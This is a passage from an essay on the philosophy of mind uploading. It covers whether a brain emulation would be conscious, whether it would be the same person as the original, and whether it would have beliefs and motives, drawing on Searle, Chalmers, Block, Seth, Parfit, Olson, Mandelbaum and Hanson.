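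John Searle's biological naturalism has a similar consequence. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) describes it as the view that conscious states are irreducible higher-level properties of lower-level neurobiological states. Searle considered a machine that reproduced the firing of every neuron in a brain, and objected that it would be "simulating the wrong things about the brain". *Against Neural Chauvinism* (Cuda, 1985) quotes this remark to argue against it. Searle thought that the brain's power to produce mental states is what matters, and that the pattern of firing doesn't capture it. His remark doesn't identify which properties of a neuron have this power, so an engineer couldn't tell from it what else to copy.

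Integrated information theory also counts against uploading, but for a reason unrelated to biology. It holds that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects among a system's physical parts, and that these parts must affect one another in a way that can't be broken down into the effects of separate pieces. Seth explains that a network with the right physical loops would have some consciousness whatever it was made of, but a network in which signals only travel forward would have none.

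In an upload, the loops exist only in the program. One simulated neuron affects another because a processor fetches a number, changes it and stores it, and the processor's own circuits are not connected like those of a brain. Someone who accepted the theory could instead build a machine with a separate physical part for each neuron. That machine might be conscious, but copying it would mean building another one.

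### Twelve letters

Block's most discussed evidence against the functional theories comes from an experiment published by the psychologist George Sperling in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When he asked for as many letters as possible, they could report only three or four of the twelve. In other trials, Sperling cued one row after the letters had disappeared, and people could report three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. They couldn't have known in advance which row to memorise, so when the cue came they must still have had information about at least nine of the letters.

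People in this experiment also have the impression of having seen the whole display. Block concludes that experience overflows access, meaning that a person consciously sees more than she can report or reason about. Mandelbaum uses this as part of his case against uploading, and the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The subjects consciously see all twelve letters.
2. They can access only three or four.
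3. If being conscious were the same as being accessible, they could report every letter they consciously saw.
4. So consciousness is not accessibility, and global workspace theory is false.
5. Higher-order thought theory has the same problem, and the biological theory doesn't, so overflow supports the biological theory.

Premise 1 relies on the subjects' impression that they saw everything. But they might have seen a few letters clearly and the rest only as letter-like shapes, while their brains held the details unconsciously until the cue made one row conscious. Mandelbaum acknowledges that Ian Phillips interprets the evidence differently from Block, as do Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum. Sperling's method probably can't settle the matter, because a subject can't describe the letters she supposedly saw but couldn't access.

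A defender of the workspace theory could also reject premise 3. Each of the twelve letters was available to the subject when the cue came, because she could have reported any of them, although not all twelve. Mandelbaum himself describes the theory as requiring only that a state be ready for other processes to use.

Step 5 is the least convincing because overflow would refute one idea about which functions matter for consciousness without showing that function isn't enough. If overflow is real and global workspace theory is false, consciousness might depend on activity circulating within the visual cortex, as in recurrent processing theory. An emulation of every neuron in the visual cortex would include that activity. If someone showed the upload Sperling's letters, it would report three or four and insist that it had seen twelve.

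In a comment under Hanson's *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a former student of Mandelbaum's complained that Hanson had skipped this argument. The student's version starts from the explicit premise that if overflow exists, experience must depend on more than the connectome. That premise needs a defence, which the letter experiment can't provide. The student thinks the argument probably fails.

### The explanatory gap

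Block's other argument is that the functional theories can't account for the explanatory gap, which is our current inability to explain how seeing red could be the same thing as a pattern of activity in neurons. If consciousness were merely a functional property, he argues, there should be no such gap.

Mandelbaum includes the argument only for completeness. In a footnote he says he doesn't see how it helps the biological theory, which seems to have the same gap. This criticism is fair, because an explanation in terms of ions crossing a membrane would leave someone just as puzzled about why red looks the way it does.

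Chalmers uses the same observation in favour of uploading. We have no idea how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and he thinks the two are equally hard to explain. Unless someone finds a principled difference between them, he would assume that both can be conscious. Critics can reply that the evidence isn't equal, since every system we know to be conscious is alive. But all those systems also have the kind of organisation that functionalists consider important, so we can't tell from them whether life or organisation matters.

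### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, replying to Chalmers, argued similarly that a computer can simulate every reaction in photosynthesis without producing any sugar. If consciousness is a biological process like photosynthesis, simulating a brain may not produce any experience. Calling the model an emulation doesn't avoid the problem, because even a weather model that tracked every molecule of a storm wouldn't produce rain.

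The usual reply is that some things really happen when a computer simulates them. A commenter on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* gives the example of a simulated calculator, which does add and multiply. To explain why this is true of only some things, Chalmers uses the idea of an organisational invariant, a property that any two systems share if their parts affect one another in the same pattern. Being a computer is an organisational invariant, so a simulated computer is a computer, but being wet is not, because it requires water. If consciousness is an organisational invariant, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain will be conscious.

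The examples can't settle the dispute, because comparing consciousness to rain assumes that it depends on the material, and comparing it to arithmetic assumes that it doesn't. Seth makes the more modest claim that a simulation is guaranteed to produce consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

The physicist Sean Carroll raised another objection when he interviewed Block for his podcast in January 2026. An accurately simulated person in the simulated storm would say she was getting wet. Seth answers that this shows nothing about whether she feels wet, unless we already assume that computation is enough for experience.

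Block told Carroll that a computer can carry out computations that describe freezing without anything freezing. Reasoning is arguably different, because a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning may well be reasoning. Block doesn't claim to know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning. If he is right about reasoning, an upload could think as the original did without any experience of thinking.

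### Replacing neurons one at a time

Critics of functionalism have long tried to describe systems that have the right organisation and obviously feel nothing. In *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Pautz and Stoljar quote a case of Block's in which about a billion people in China communicate with one another and control an artificial body by radio. For an hour, the system is functionally equivalent to you. Block thinks there is at least a doubt about whether it feels anything. Searle suggested water pipes or wind machines instead of people.

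Chalmers responded in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. He returned to the argument in his later essay on uploading, where he asked what would happen during a gradual upload.

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip gives exactly the outputs that its neuron would have given, whatever its inputs. The surgeons do the same for anything else in her brain that matters, including parts smaller than a neuron. Each new part affects its neighbours as the old one did, so she behaves as she would have without the surgery. She says throughout that she is conscious. By the end her brain contains no living tissue. Chalmers considers what could have happened to her experience:

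- It might have vanished suddenly. In that case, a single replacement took her from full consciousness to none. But the surgeons could have replaced that one neuron in ten smaller steps. Her experience would then either have faded over those steps or vanished at one of them, and they could divide that step again. Eventually, either her experience fades or her entire conscious life depends on one minute component, which Chalmers thinks extremely unlikely.
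- It might have faded. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white, or hear but not see. Yet she would still call the sunset red, and would probably still believe that nothing had changed. She would be conscious but deeply mistaken about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too.
- It might have stayed. Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible possibility. If he is right, the finished upload is conscious.

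The argument so far leaves open whether her experiences would be the same as before. Chalmers addresses this with a thought experiment called dancing qualia. Suppose a silicon copy of her visual cortex made tomatoes look blue. Surgeons could install it beside the original, with a switch between the two. Each time they flipped the switch, the tomato in front of her would change from looking red to looking blue, or back. She would notice nothing, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain. Chalmers thinks this is too strange to believe, and concludes that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences.

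Moravec's patient, who presses a button to compare his brain tissue with a program, is doing much the same experiment. The surgeon couldn't learn much from his report that he feels no difference, because a program that matches the tissue would make him say that whether or not he felt one.

Block told Carroll about people who might see colours reversed. Two genetic variants each cause a form of red-green colour blindness by putting the same pigment in two kinds of light-sensitive cell. Someone with both variants would have the two pigments swapped. She would name colours much as everyone else does but, on certain untested assumptions, red would look to her as green looks to others. Her brain would also respond to red light as other people's brains respond to green, so her case wouldn't refute Chalmers. It would show that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar experience, so an upload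 would have to copy her internal states too.

### The premise that critics reject

Seth reports several objections to the replacement argument. Block objects that it begs the question, because if consciousness depends on biology, then removing the biology will affect it. The woman needn't notice, since people can miss large changes in what they see. Chalmers could reply that people usually miss such changes because their attention is elsewhere, whereas she can stare at the sunset for as long as she likes. But the chips control her attention and judgement as well as her sight, so they would make her judge that all was well even if she no longer saw any red.

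Other critics reject an earlier premise, that a silicon part could do everything a neuron does. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living parts with non-living ones will inevitably change how the system works and behaves, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing all influence neurons. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling gas that passes freely through cell membranes. A chip would have to detect it in impractically many places. Cao thinks evolution has made the brain's functions depend on so many quirks of its material that silicon probably could not perform them.

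Chalmers acknowledges that he assumes such duplicates are possible. He calls this "a substantive claim" that would be false if some part of the brain worked in a way no computer could calculate. Seth doubts that we can learn much about the real world by imagining a replacement that the laws of nature may not allow.

Cao's objection is different from Block's. If silicon can't do what neurons do, an upload will behave differently from the original, and in principle a good enough test could detect the difference. Hanson and Chalmers would say that such a system wasn't the upload they meant. If Block is right, an upload could behave just as the original would and still feel nothing, so no test of its behaviour would reveal the failure. Evidence about nitric oxide supports Cao's objection but lends little support to Block's.

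The objection about nitric oxide is also weaker against uploading than against putting a chip in a living brain. The chip has to respond to real nitric oxide, whereas an upload's program simulates the gas along with everything else. The program can calculate how the gas spreads, although the calculation might be enormous.

A real upload would probably match the brain only approximately, so an argument about exact duplicates doesn't strictly apply to it. Chalmers could reply that a small error is unlikely to end consciousness, since people remain conscious through illness, tiredness and a few drinks. That reply seems reasonable if all the errors are small, but less so if the engineers left out a whole brain process.

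The argument also conflicts with integrated information theory. The theory might allow experience to continue if each chip sits where its neuron was and has the same physical connections. But if a central computer then takes over the work of all the chips, experience could disappear while the woman carries on talking. Chalmers would find this incredible, but the theory's supporters already accept that systems can behave alike and differ in consciousness.

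### The debate since 2025

In an article published online in April 2025 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On his account, brains constantly predict the state of the body to keep it alive, and emotions are how some of those predictions feel. He sees no clear boundary between what a brain does and what it is. Even a single neuron maintains itself. One study he cites suggests that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so a spike that an emulation treats as a signal may also help maintain the cell.

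Seth uses an example from engineering to show how closely a function can depend on its material. Adrian Thompson used a program that imitates evolution to find useful configurations for reprogrammable chips. Some worked only because of where components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others depended on room temperature. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, because it can't outlive its hardware. Seth suspects that if brains compute at all, they do it this way, because keeping software independent of hardware requires constant error correction, and brains use too little energy for that.

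This idea is awkward for supporters of uploading, who want to move a mind from one machine to another. But a programmer could simulate one of Thompson's chips, including its temperature and power supply, and get the right output. Seth accepts that an ordinary computer might approximate mortal computations, but leaves open whether that would be enough for consciousness.

Seth gives good reasons to think that mind and metabolism are entangled in animals, but it is harder to show that they have to be. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and says it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Seth doesn't insist that consciousness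 requires carbon, and he says that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026, published online in 2025) presents his own version of the biological view. He distinguishes roles from realizers. Adding two numbers is a role, and gears, relays or transistors can all realize it. He suggests that the computations that go with consciousness may produce experience only when a particular kind of mechanism carries them out. Unlike Seth, Block thinks the mechanism matters and not the material, so he would allow that neurons built with different ions might be conscious.

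In the interview with Carroll, Block speculated that the important mechanism is the combination of electrical and chemical signalling. Comb jellies have an almost entirely electrical nervous system at one stage of life, and he suggested that they were an evolutionary dead end, whereas animals with electrochemical systems became much more complex. He conceded that the evidence is changing. Even if he is right about the jellies, the comparison would show only that chemical synapses help animals evolve complex behaviour, not that they produce experience.

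SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) points out that the mechanism that realizes one computation may itself be carrying out smaller computations. Block recognises this difficulty, and replies that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that isn't computational. An engineer could respond by modelling the ions too, so that the upload contained a counterpart of everything Block had called a realizer. Block would then have to say that modelled ions aren't enough, which would raise the same dispute as the simulated storm.

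In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sorts biological naturalism into two types and finds neither entirely compelling. One type holds that computers lack some broad functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism. That might be a good reason to doubt that today's chatbots are conscious, but it gives little reason to doubt that a working upload would be, since an upload can by definition do what the original person did.

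The exchange continues with Block's commentary on Seth, "A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)", due in the same journal in 2026. The blog Meditations on Digital Minds calls Seth's article probably the most developed case for biological naturalism, although the blog's author thought the view poorly motivated before reading it.

### What can be said without an established theory

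Block told Carroll that if he had to assign a probability, he would give 50% to each side. He said we can judge an alien being only by comparing it with ourselves, and we don't know whether to compare its computations or the mechanisms underneath them. AI researchers seem more confident. Schwitzgebel's book draft *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 of them, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. The survey was about AI in general, but someone who thinks a computer program could be conscious has little reason to make an exception for a faithful copy of a human brain.

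Better instruments may not resolve the disagreement. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper points out that no theory is developed enough for us to trust a measurement of consciousness. Even if one were, its predictions might hold for human brains but not for machines.

Block thinks the most promising test would be to train an AI on text without any first-person descriptions of experience and see whether it developed a first-person point of view anyway. This test can't work for an upload, because an upload is copied from the brain of someone who has talked about their feelings since childhood. Engineers would expect it to say "I feel sad" under any theory of consciousness.

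Hanson, who is otherwise dismissive of Mandelbaum's paper, fully concedes this point. He writes that the only data we seem to have about consciousness is that many of us feel compelled to believe that some part of us is conscious now. An upload would feel compelled to believe the same about itself, and everyone else would remain unsure. He can't imagine what further data could settle the question, and expects the uncertainty to last until somebody finds some. On this point, he objects only that supporters of emulation have long known it.

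Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. This prediction is probably right, but they would also behave normally if Block were right, so the change of opinion wouldn't be evidence that they are conscious.

Someone deciding whether to upload has to consider two separate risks. If we assume that an upload can be conscious only if the right organisation is enough, then

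*P*(conscious) = *P*(organisation is enough) × *P*(this upload has the right organisation, if organisation is enough).

If she accepts Block's 50% for the first probability and thinks there is a 60% chance that the engineers have copied everything relevant, the chance that the upload would be conscious is 30%. That leaves aside whether the upload would be her. Better scanning could raise the 60% but not the 50%, so even a perfect scan would leave the chance at 50%.

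These probabilities matter even to an employer who only wants the upload's work. If the upload has a 30% chance of being conscious, then using the equivalent of torture to change its values, a method Hanson mentioned, has a 30% chance of hurting someone.

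## Whether an upload would be the same person

A conscious upload with all of a woman's memories might still be somebody else. Two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing, and if she uploads in order to go on living, she wants to be the upload, not just resemble it.

Philosophers distinguish numerical sameness from qualitative sameness. Two new coins from the same mint are qualitatively the same if nobody can tell them apart, but they are not numerically the same, because there are two of them. A woman of eighty is numerically the same person as the girl in her first school photograph, although qualitatively they have little in common. Whether an upload of her brain would be her is a question about numerical sameness.

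Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. On his view, the twin has the same kinds of experience as he does because their brains have the same organisation. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Organisation may therefore be enough for consciousness but not for identity. The philosopher Eric Olson makes a similar point about the Rosetta Stone in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. A replica made today might match the stone down to the last atom, but it would not date from the second century BC.

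### What the theories of identity imply

On a biological theory of identity, a person survives only as long as her brain or her living body does. On a psychological theory, she survives if someone in the future has memories, beliefs and a character that come from hers in the right way. On a closest-continuer theory, she is whichever later being continues her most closely, provided it does so closely enough.

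If we assume that uploads are conscious, the theories give these verdicts:

| Case | Biological | Psychological | Closest continuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan destroys her brain | She dies | She survives as the upload | She survives as the upload |
| The scan leaves her alive | She survives in her body | Two candidates, so the theory needs an extra rule | She survives in her body |
| Engineers make two uploads and her brain is gone | She dies | Two candidates, so the theory needs an extra rule | A tie, so probably neither is her |
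| Surgeons replace her brain bit by bit | She dies at some point along the way | She survives | She survives |

If a scan destroys the brain, whether the upload is the same person depends on whether a person can survive without any of her original matter. Psychological theorists think she can, but biological theorists disagree.

If a woman survives the scan used to make her upload, the important premise is that one person can't be two. If she were both the woman who gets up from the scanner and the upload, those two would be the same person, even though one is eating breakfast and the other is not. Most people would say that she is the one eating breakfast, but a purely psychological theory gives no reason to prefer that answer, because the upload has her memories too.

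If a woman's brain is destroyed and engineers make two uploads from the same scan in the same way, nothing could make one of them her and not the other, since neither has her original body. The conclusion about gradual replacement depends on the premise that replacing one tiny part never ends a person's life.

### The duplication argument

The best-known argument that destructive uploading is death starts from the case in which the original survives:

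1. If a scan leaves the woman alive, the upload is not her.
2. Destroying her body would change nothing about the upload or about how engineers made it.
3. Whether the upload is her depends only on the upload and how it came from her, and not on whether a rival candidate exists.
4. So if the scan destroys her body, the upload is still not her.
5. Nobody else is her either, so she has died.

Chalmers gives a shorter version of the argument, in which a man called Dave is scanned and there are then two candidates for being him, the biological BioDave and the digital DigiDave. The first premise is that DigiDave is not Dave. Chalmers supports it by asking who should keep Dave's possessions and friends. It seems natural that BioDave should, and the natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave.

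A closest-continuer theorist rejects premise 3. On this theory, the upload is not the woman while her body is alive, but would have been if her body had died. Some facts about a person do depend on events elsewhere. A girl can become her parents' eldest living child because her brother dies in another country. It is harder to believe that personal identity does, since whether I survive an operation shouldn't depend on what happens in the next room.

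The closest-continuer theory looks even stranger if brains can be preserved. Chalmers considers a future in which technicians make uploads from a preserved brain and later revive the brain. Suppose an upload has lived as the woman for fifty years when technicians revive her brain. The closest-continuer theorist must say that this operation, which didn't touch the upload, means either that the upload has just stopped being her or that it never was her.

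Many psychological theorists add a rule against branching, so that continuity preserves a person only if exactly one later person has it. Olson points out that if Martians secretly scanned his brain without harming it and ran the result, this rule would mean that he ceased to exist in the middle of a sentence, and that someone with his body and false memories of his life finished it. A theorist could avoid this by adding that the person with the original body is always the one who survives. But anyone who believes in ordinary uploading already thinks that people can survive without their bodies, so it is unclear why the body should matter here. Olson complains that such rules are arbitrary, and he seems right, since their only apparent justification is that they prevent an embarrassing answer.

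### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit, whose work Chalmers follows closely here, would accept the argument but deny that its conclusion is bad news. He reasons from a case in which surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body. People can survive the loss of one hemisphere, so if only one half had woken up, the patient would presumably have survived. It would be odd if he died because the other half woke up too. Yet he can't be identical to both of the people who wake.

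Parfit concludes that the patient is identical to neither of the two resulting people and has lost nothing important. Each of them is connected to him by shared memories and intentions, a relation Parfit calls R, and this relation is what gave the patient reason to care about his future. If Parfit is right, a woman who uploads might, strictly speaking, cease to exist and still get almost everything she wanted from survival. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best answer to the duplication argument is to treat a non-destructive upload as a split of this kind.

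Olson tests the reply by imagining kidnappers who will scan his brain without harming it, run an upload, and then torture either him or the upload, whichever he chooses. If uploading preserved what matters, he ought to be indifferent, at least if he were choosing selfishly. He would much rather they tortured the upload, and suspects that most people would agree.

I suspect most people would share Olson's reaction, but it is less clear how much that proves. Everyone's future has so far happened to their own body, so we would probably react this way whether or not it was justified. Olson says that he isn't very confident and that his reaction may be mistaken. His example does show that sincerely accepting Parfit's view takes more than intellectual agreement, because a person would have to fear the upload's pain tomorrow as she fears her own.

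### Branching identity

Supporters of branching identity, such as Michael Cerullo, go further than Parfit and hold that a person's stream of consciousness can divide and continue in two places, so that both BioDave and DigiDave wake up as Dave. Cerullo argues that the stream continues in any conscious being with at least half of the original's psychological structure.

The main evidence comes from brain surgery. Some patients with severe epilepsy have had an operation that cuts most of the connections between the two halves of the brain, and in certain tests the halves then seem to act independently. People who lose either half entirely appear to remain the same person. If either half alone would have been enough for the patient to survive, the simplest account of the operation may be that the patient continues in both.

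This evidence supports uploading less than it first appears to. Philosophers have never agreed on how many selves a patient with a divided brain has. Each half is also living tissue from the original brain, so a biological theorist could accept that people branch when their brains divide and still deny that they branch when someone copies them. Supporters reply that the difference between dividing and copying is an accident of biology, since the two would be the same operation for a mind in software. That is true if minds can run as software without losing their identity, which is the point in dispute.

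Cerullo concludes that destroying the brain during the scan is better than sparing it, because a surviving brain would only go on to die in the usual way. This doesn't seem to follow. If a person with twenty years left to live would survive as both the upload and the original, sparing her brain would give her those years in addition to whatever the upload got. She would have no reason to give them up.

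Branching also has to be logically consistent. If the woman is identical to both BioDave's counterpart in the hospital and the upload, then those two are identical to each other, and there is only one of them. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* addresses this by distinguishing types from tokens. The word "level" contains five letter tokens but only three letter types, and one person might similarly have two tokens.

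Olson describes another solution, on which a person is stretched out in time as a railway line is stretched out in space. Just as two lines can share a track for some miles and then separate, two people might share a body and a life until the scan and then separate. Neither turns into the other, so there is no contradiction. This solution requires a very generous view of what exists, which also includes an object consisting of you until midnight and a stranger from then on. Nobody would take comfort from that object's survival. The supporter still has to explain why a woman and her later upload together make up a person when you and a later stranger do not. If the explanation is that she has reason to care about the upload as she cares about herself, the argument returns to the earlier discussion of Parfit and the kidnappers.

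### Programs and running instances

Ray Kurzweil argues that our atoms come and go while a pattern persists, like the shape of water flowing past rocks in a stream. If a person is such a pattern, copying it to a computer moves the person there, and copying it twice does no harm.

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who has written several critiques of uploading, replies that this confuses a program with something that runs it. She told the Templeton Foundation that a program is abstract, like an equation, and that minds aren't equations. In The Humanist's *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age*, she says each of us is "a particular instantiation", so she wouldn't be a program even if her brain ran one.

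Suppose two laptops run the same chess program, each with a different game in progress. If one laptop is destroyed, its game ends, even though the program still exists on the other. According to Schneider, a person is more like the game in progress than the program, so the code could survive without the person surviving.

Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case one person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. He adds that the leading theories of identity all treat the mind as a concrete thing, and concludes that Chalmers, who also treats it as concrete, has no sound argument for uploading.

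A worse problem for the pattern view is that patterns are abstract objects, which don't change. Olson notes that he is sometimes awake and sometimes asleep, whereas a pattern can't be first one way and then another. When people move chairs from a square into a circle, the square doesn't become round, but the chairs take on a different pattern. So a person who wakes up in the morning is something that has a pattern, not the pattern itself.

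Mark Gubrud, who writes about emerging technology, thinks that the pattern is a soul under a scientific name. Moravec wrote that if the process in his head continues, he continues, and "the rest is mere jelly". Gubrud objects that nothing known to science leaves the brain during a scan. A machine measures one object and makes corresponding changes in another, as a photocopier does, and only the habit of calling this a "transfer" suggests that the person has moved.

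A supporter of uploading can concede most of this, including Schneider's view that a person is a running process, and reply that a process can sometimes continue on new hardware. If the owner of the drowned laptop had saved her game, she could load it on another machine and continue from the same position, and most players would call it the same game. Schneider's distinction shows that having the same program isn't enough to make an upload the same person, but not that a process must stay in the machine where it began.

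To show that, critics need a claim about what sort of thing a person is. Olson thinks that people are material things, most likely animals, and that a material thing can replace all its matter over time but not all at once, which is why you can't send a shoe or a dog by telegraph. The organism that lies down in the scanner stays there, alive or dead, and the computer was never an embryo. Schneider and Joseph Corabi similarly argue that uploading would involve a gap in a person's existence, which material things can't have. Olson says that he can't follow their argument for the claim about gaps, though he suspects for his own reason that the conclusion is true.

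Olson's argument is valid, and it explains why the duplication cases are so troubling without relying on them. It won't persuade anyone who thinks she is a process in her brain rather than the animal that contains it. The saved game example supports her view and the dog example supports Olson's, but we can't tell from either whether a person is more like a saved game or a dog.

### Gradual replacement

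Chalmers thinks that the safest way to upload is slowly. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same job, then another 1% the next month, and so on for 100 months. Chalmers argues:

1. After each month, the system is the same person as it was the month before.
2. If each is the same person as the last, the finished upload is the same person as Dave.
3. So the finished upload is Dave.

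The second premise is the same rule of logic that causes trouble for branching. Anyone who denies the first premise must say that replacing some 1% of the brain was fatal. As in his argument about consciousness, Chalmers would keep dividing that 1% until his opponent had to claim that losing a single neuron can kill a person. If so, the ordinary death of neurons might already be killing us.

This argument has the same form as a puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking enough grains one at a time leaves no heap. A critic can likewise say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave fades out over the 100 months without any one operation killing him. Chalmers finds this strange, and asks why we should think that Dave is gradually dying instead of living throughout. He also argues that if Dave's consciousness continues as a single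 stream, that seems an excellent reason to say that he is still there. Whether it would continue depends on the arguments about replaced neurons and consciousness.

Moravec's patient, who feels no difference as the surgeon works down through his brain, seems to support Chalmers. Gubrud answers that a person whose brain cells all died at once, faster than signals could travel between them, would also feel no difference, so feeling no difference doesn't show that the patient survives.

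Chalmers then considers faster replacement. If Dave survives replacement over years, he would presumably survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. Instant destructive uploading is the limit of this series, so perhaps he survives that too. Chalmers thinks the pessimist should resist this last step by arguing that the partly replaced brains in between are essential to Dave's survival. Similarly, a ship is arguably still the same ship after its owner replaces every plank over several years, but if he burns it and builds another to the same design, the result is a new ship.

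Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic about slow uploading as well as fast because they think both raise the same problems. Their view conflicts with the common-sense idea that a ship can survive the gradual replacement of its parts, and perhaps with Olson's principle that a material thing can change all its parts if it does so gradually. But Dave may not survive even if the principle is true. A living body replaces its matter by turning food into tissue, and a circuit in a distant computer, connected by radio, doesn't obviously become part of an animal. If Dave is an animal, each operation may remove part of him without replacing it.

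Gradual replacement also does not fully avoid the problem of duplication. Thomas Hobbes asked what would happen if someone collected the old planks of the ship of Theseus and rebuilt the ship from them. A surgeon who kept Dave's neurons alive could in principle reassemble them, and there would again be two candidates for being Dave. Olson says only that a branching case would be much harder to construct for gradual uploading. Branching becomes easy once Dave is software. Moving him to a new computer means copying his files and deleting the old ones, as in a destructive upload. Someone who chose the gradual method to avoid being copied would have to stay in one machine and could have no backups.

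Chalmers admits that gradual uploading may not arrive in his lifetime, so people might not be able to choose it. The procedure that Sandberg and Bostrom planned in most detail cuts a preserved brain into sections, so the upload could not share a stream of consciousness with the original.

### A copy with the wrong temperament

All of these arguments assume that the upload is psychologically just like the original. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum asks what would happen to identity if it were not. People often see traits such as energy or patience as central to who they are, and a connectome-only upload would lack the chemistry behind such traits. He doubts that a listless, sickly upload of a woman full of energy and ideas would be her, even if it had her wiring.

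Mandelbaum concedes that people's personalities change during their lives, and that this may not make them different people. A placid man who becomes irritable after an illness is still the man his wife married. So a change of temperament probably isn't enough to break numerical identity, since otherwise successful treatment with antidepressants might end the patient's existence.

His point is stronger as a claim about what people want from survival. If psychological continuity is what matters, as Parfit believed, an upload without her temperament would preserve less of what she cared about. The loss would also come from the engineers' omission, not from anything that happened in her life. Recording the relevant chemistry in the scan would resolve this objection but not the duplication argument, which applies even to a perfect copy.

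### What philosophers believe

In a 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. Another 12% preferred a "further-fact" view, on which identity is something beyond the physical and psychological facts, as it would be if people had souls. The rest were undecided or gave another answer.

The survey didn't ask about uploading. It asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Chalmers reports that 38% accepted or leaned towards calling this survival and 31% death. The answers followed people's theories fairly closely:

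| View of identity | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Further-fact | 33% | 47% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |

Uploading would probably get a worse result than the teletransporter, because the teletransporter produces a living human being and so doesn't raise the question of whether a computer can be conscious. Chalmers expects biological theorists to be even more pessimistic about uploads. He himself leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it. He would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological life.

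### Immortality and superintelligence

Identity matters greatly to anyone who hopes to escape death by uploading. If the duplication argument is sound and Parfit's reply fails, she will pay for an operation that kills her and leaves a different person with her memories. That person will sincerely report that the operation worked, so even many such reports could not assure later customers that they would survive.

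Whether an upload is the same person as the original hardly matters for superintelligence, because a copy of a gifted engineer can design circuits just as well even if it is a different person.

Doubts about identity might at most make volunteers scarce, because few people will agree to a destructive scan they expect to kill them. But a laboratory that can copy an upload needs only one volunteer, and some dying people would think they had little to lose.

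## Whether an upload would have beliefs and motives

An employer who wants an upload's labour may not care whether it is the same person as the original, but she does need it to do the work. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum argues that a connectome-only upload might have no desires and perhaps no beliefs, in which case it would not help produce superintelligence.

### The argument from motivation

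His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A billion extra minds will help to solve a problem only if someone has designed them to solve it or they are motivated to do so.
2. Engineers who copied a brain without understanding it could not design a particular goal into the copy.
3. So uploads will do useful work only if they have motives of their own.
4. Having a motive involves feeling something.
5. A copy of the wiring may not feel anything.
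6. So uploads made by copying the wiring may do nothing.

Premise 2 reflects one of the attractions of uploading. A copy of a chemist was supposed to have her curiosity and ambition as well as her knowledge of chemistry, so nobody would have to program those motives. Mandelbaum supports premise 5 with the biological theory of consciousness and the evidence about neuromodulators. He is more tentative about premise 4, saying that desire "seems to involve feeling a certain way" and that being motivated has something unpleasant about it.

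Cars and calculators do things without having motives, but Mandelbaum replies in a footnote that they do so because their designers and users, who do have motives, want them to. An upload copied from a brain would have no designer in this sense.

He then extends the argument to beliefs. Many philosophers define a belief partly by how it combines with desires to cause action. For example, a woman who believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. If an upload had no desires, none of its states could play this role, so it would have no beliefs either. It would then have nothing to reason from and no desire to reason.

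Mandelbaum also mentions an argument he calls more exotic. Evidence against our beliefs hurts, and we often respond by believing more firmly. Some psychologists and philosophers think that a state that didn't behave this way wouldn't be a belief, so a mind without good or bad feelings would have no beliefs. This requirement seems too strict. Most people who believe a shop closes at six can learn without any pain that it closes at five, and a scientist who could give up a favourite hypothesis painlessly would probably be better at her job.

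Mandelbaum fears that uploads would be giant calculators that no one could control. We direct people by giving them reasons or paying them, and we direct machines by knowing how they work. Neither method would work on an upload that wanted nothing and that its makers didn't understand. To control it, the makers would have to study its mechanism in detail, which copying the brain was supposed to make unnecessary.

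### Hanson's reply

Hanson replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that an emulation by definition has the same input-output behaviour as its source. Connected to artificial eyes and hands, it would act as the original person would in the same situation. Employers could therefore select, train, instruct, pay and monitor it as they would that person.

Hanson says that, at worst, the upload's beliefs and motives would be fake, and he can't see why that would matter to an economy. Employers and armies manage without knowing whether their employees and soldiers have real motives, and teachers manage without knowing whether their students have real beliefs.

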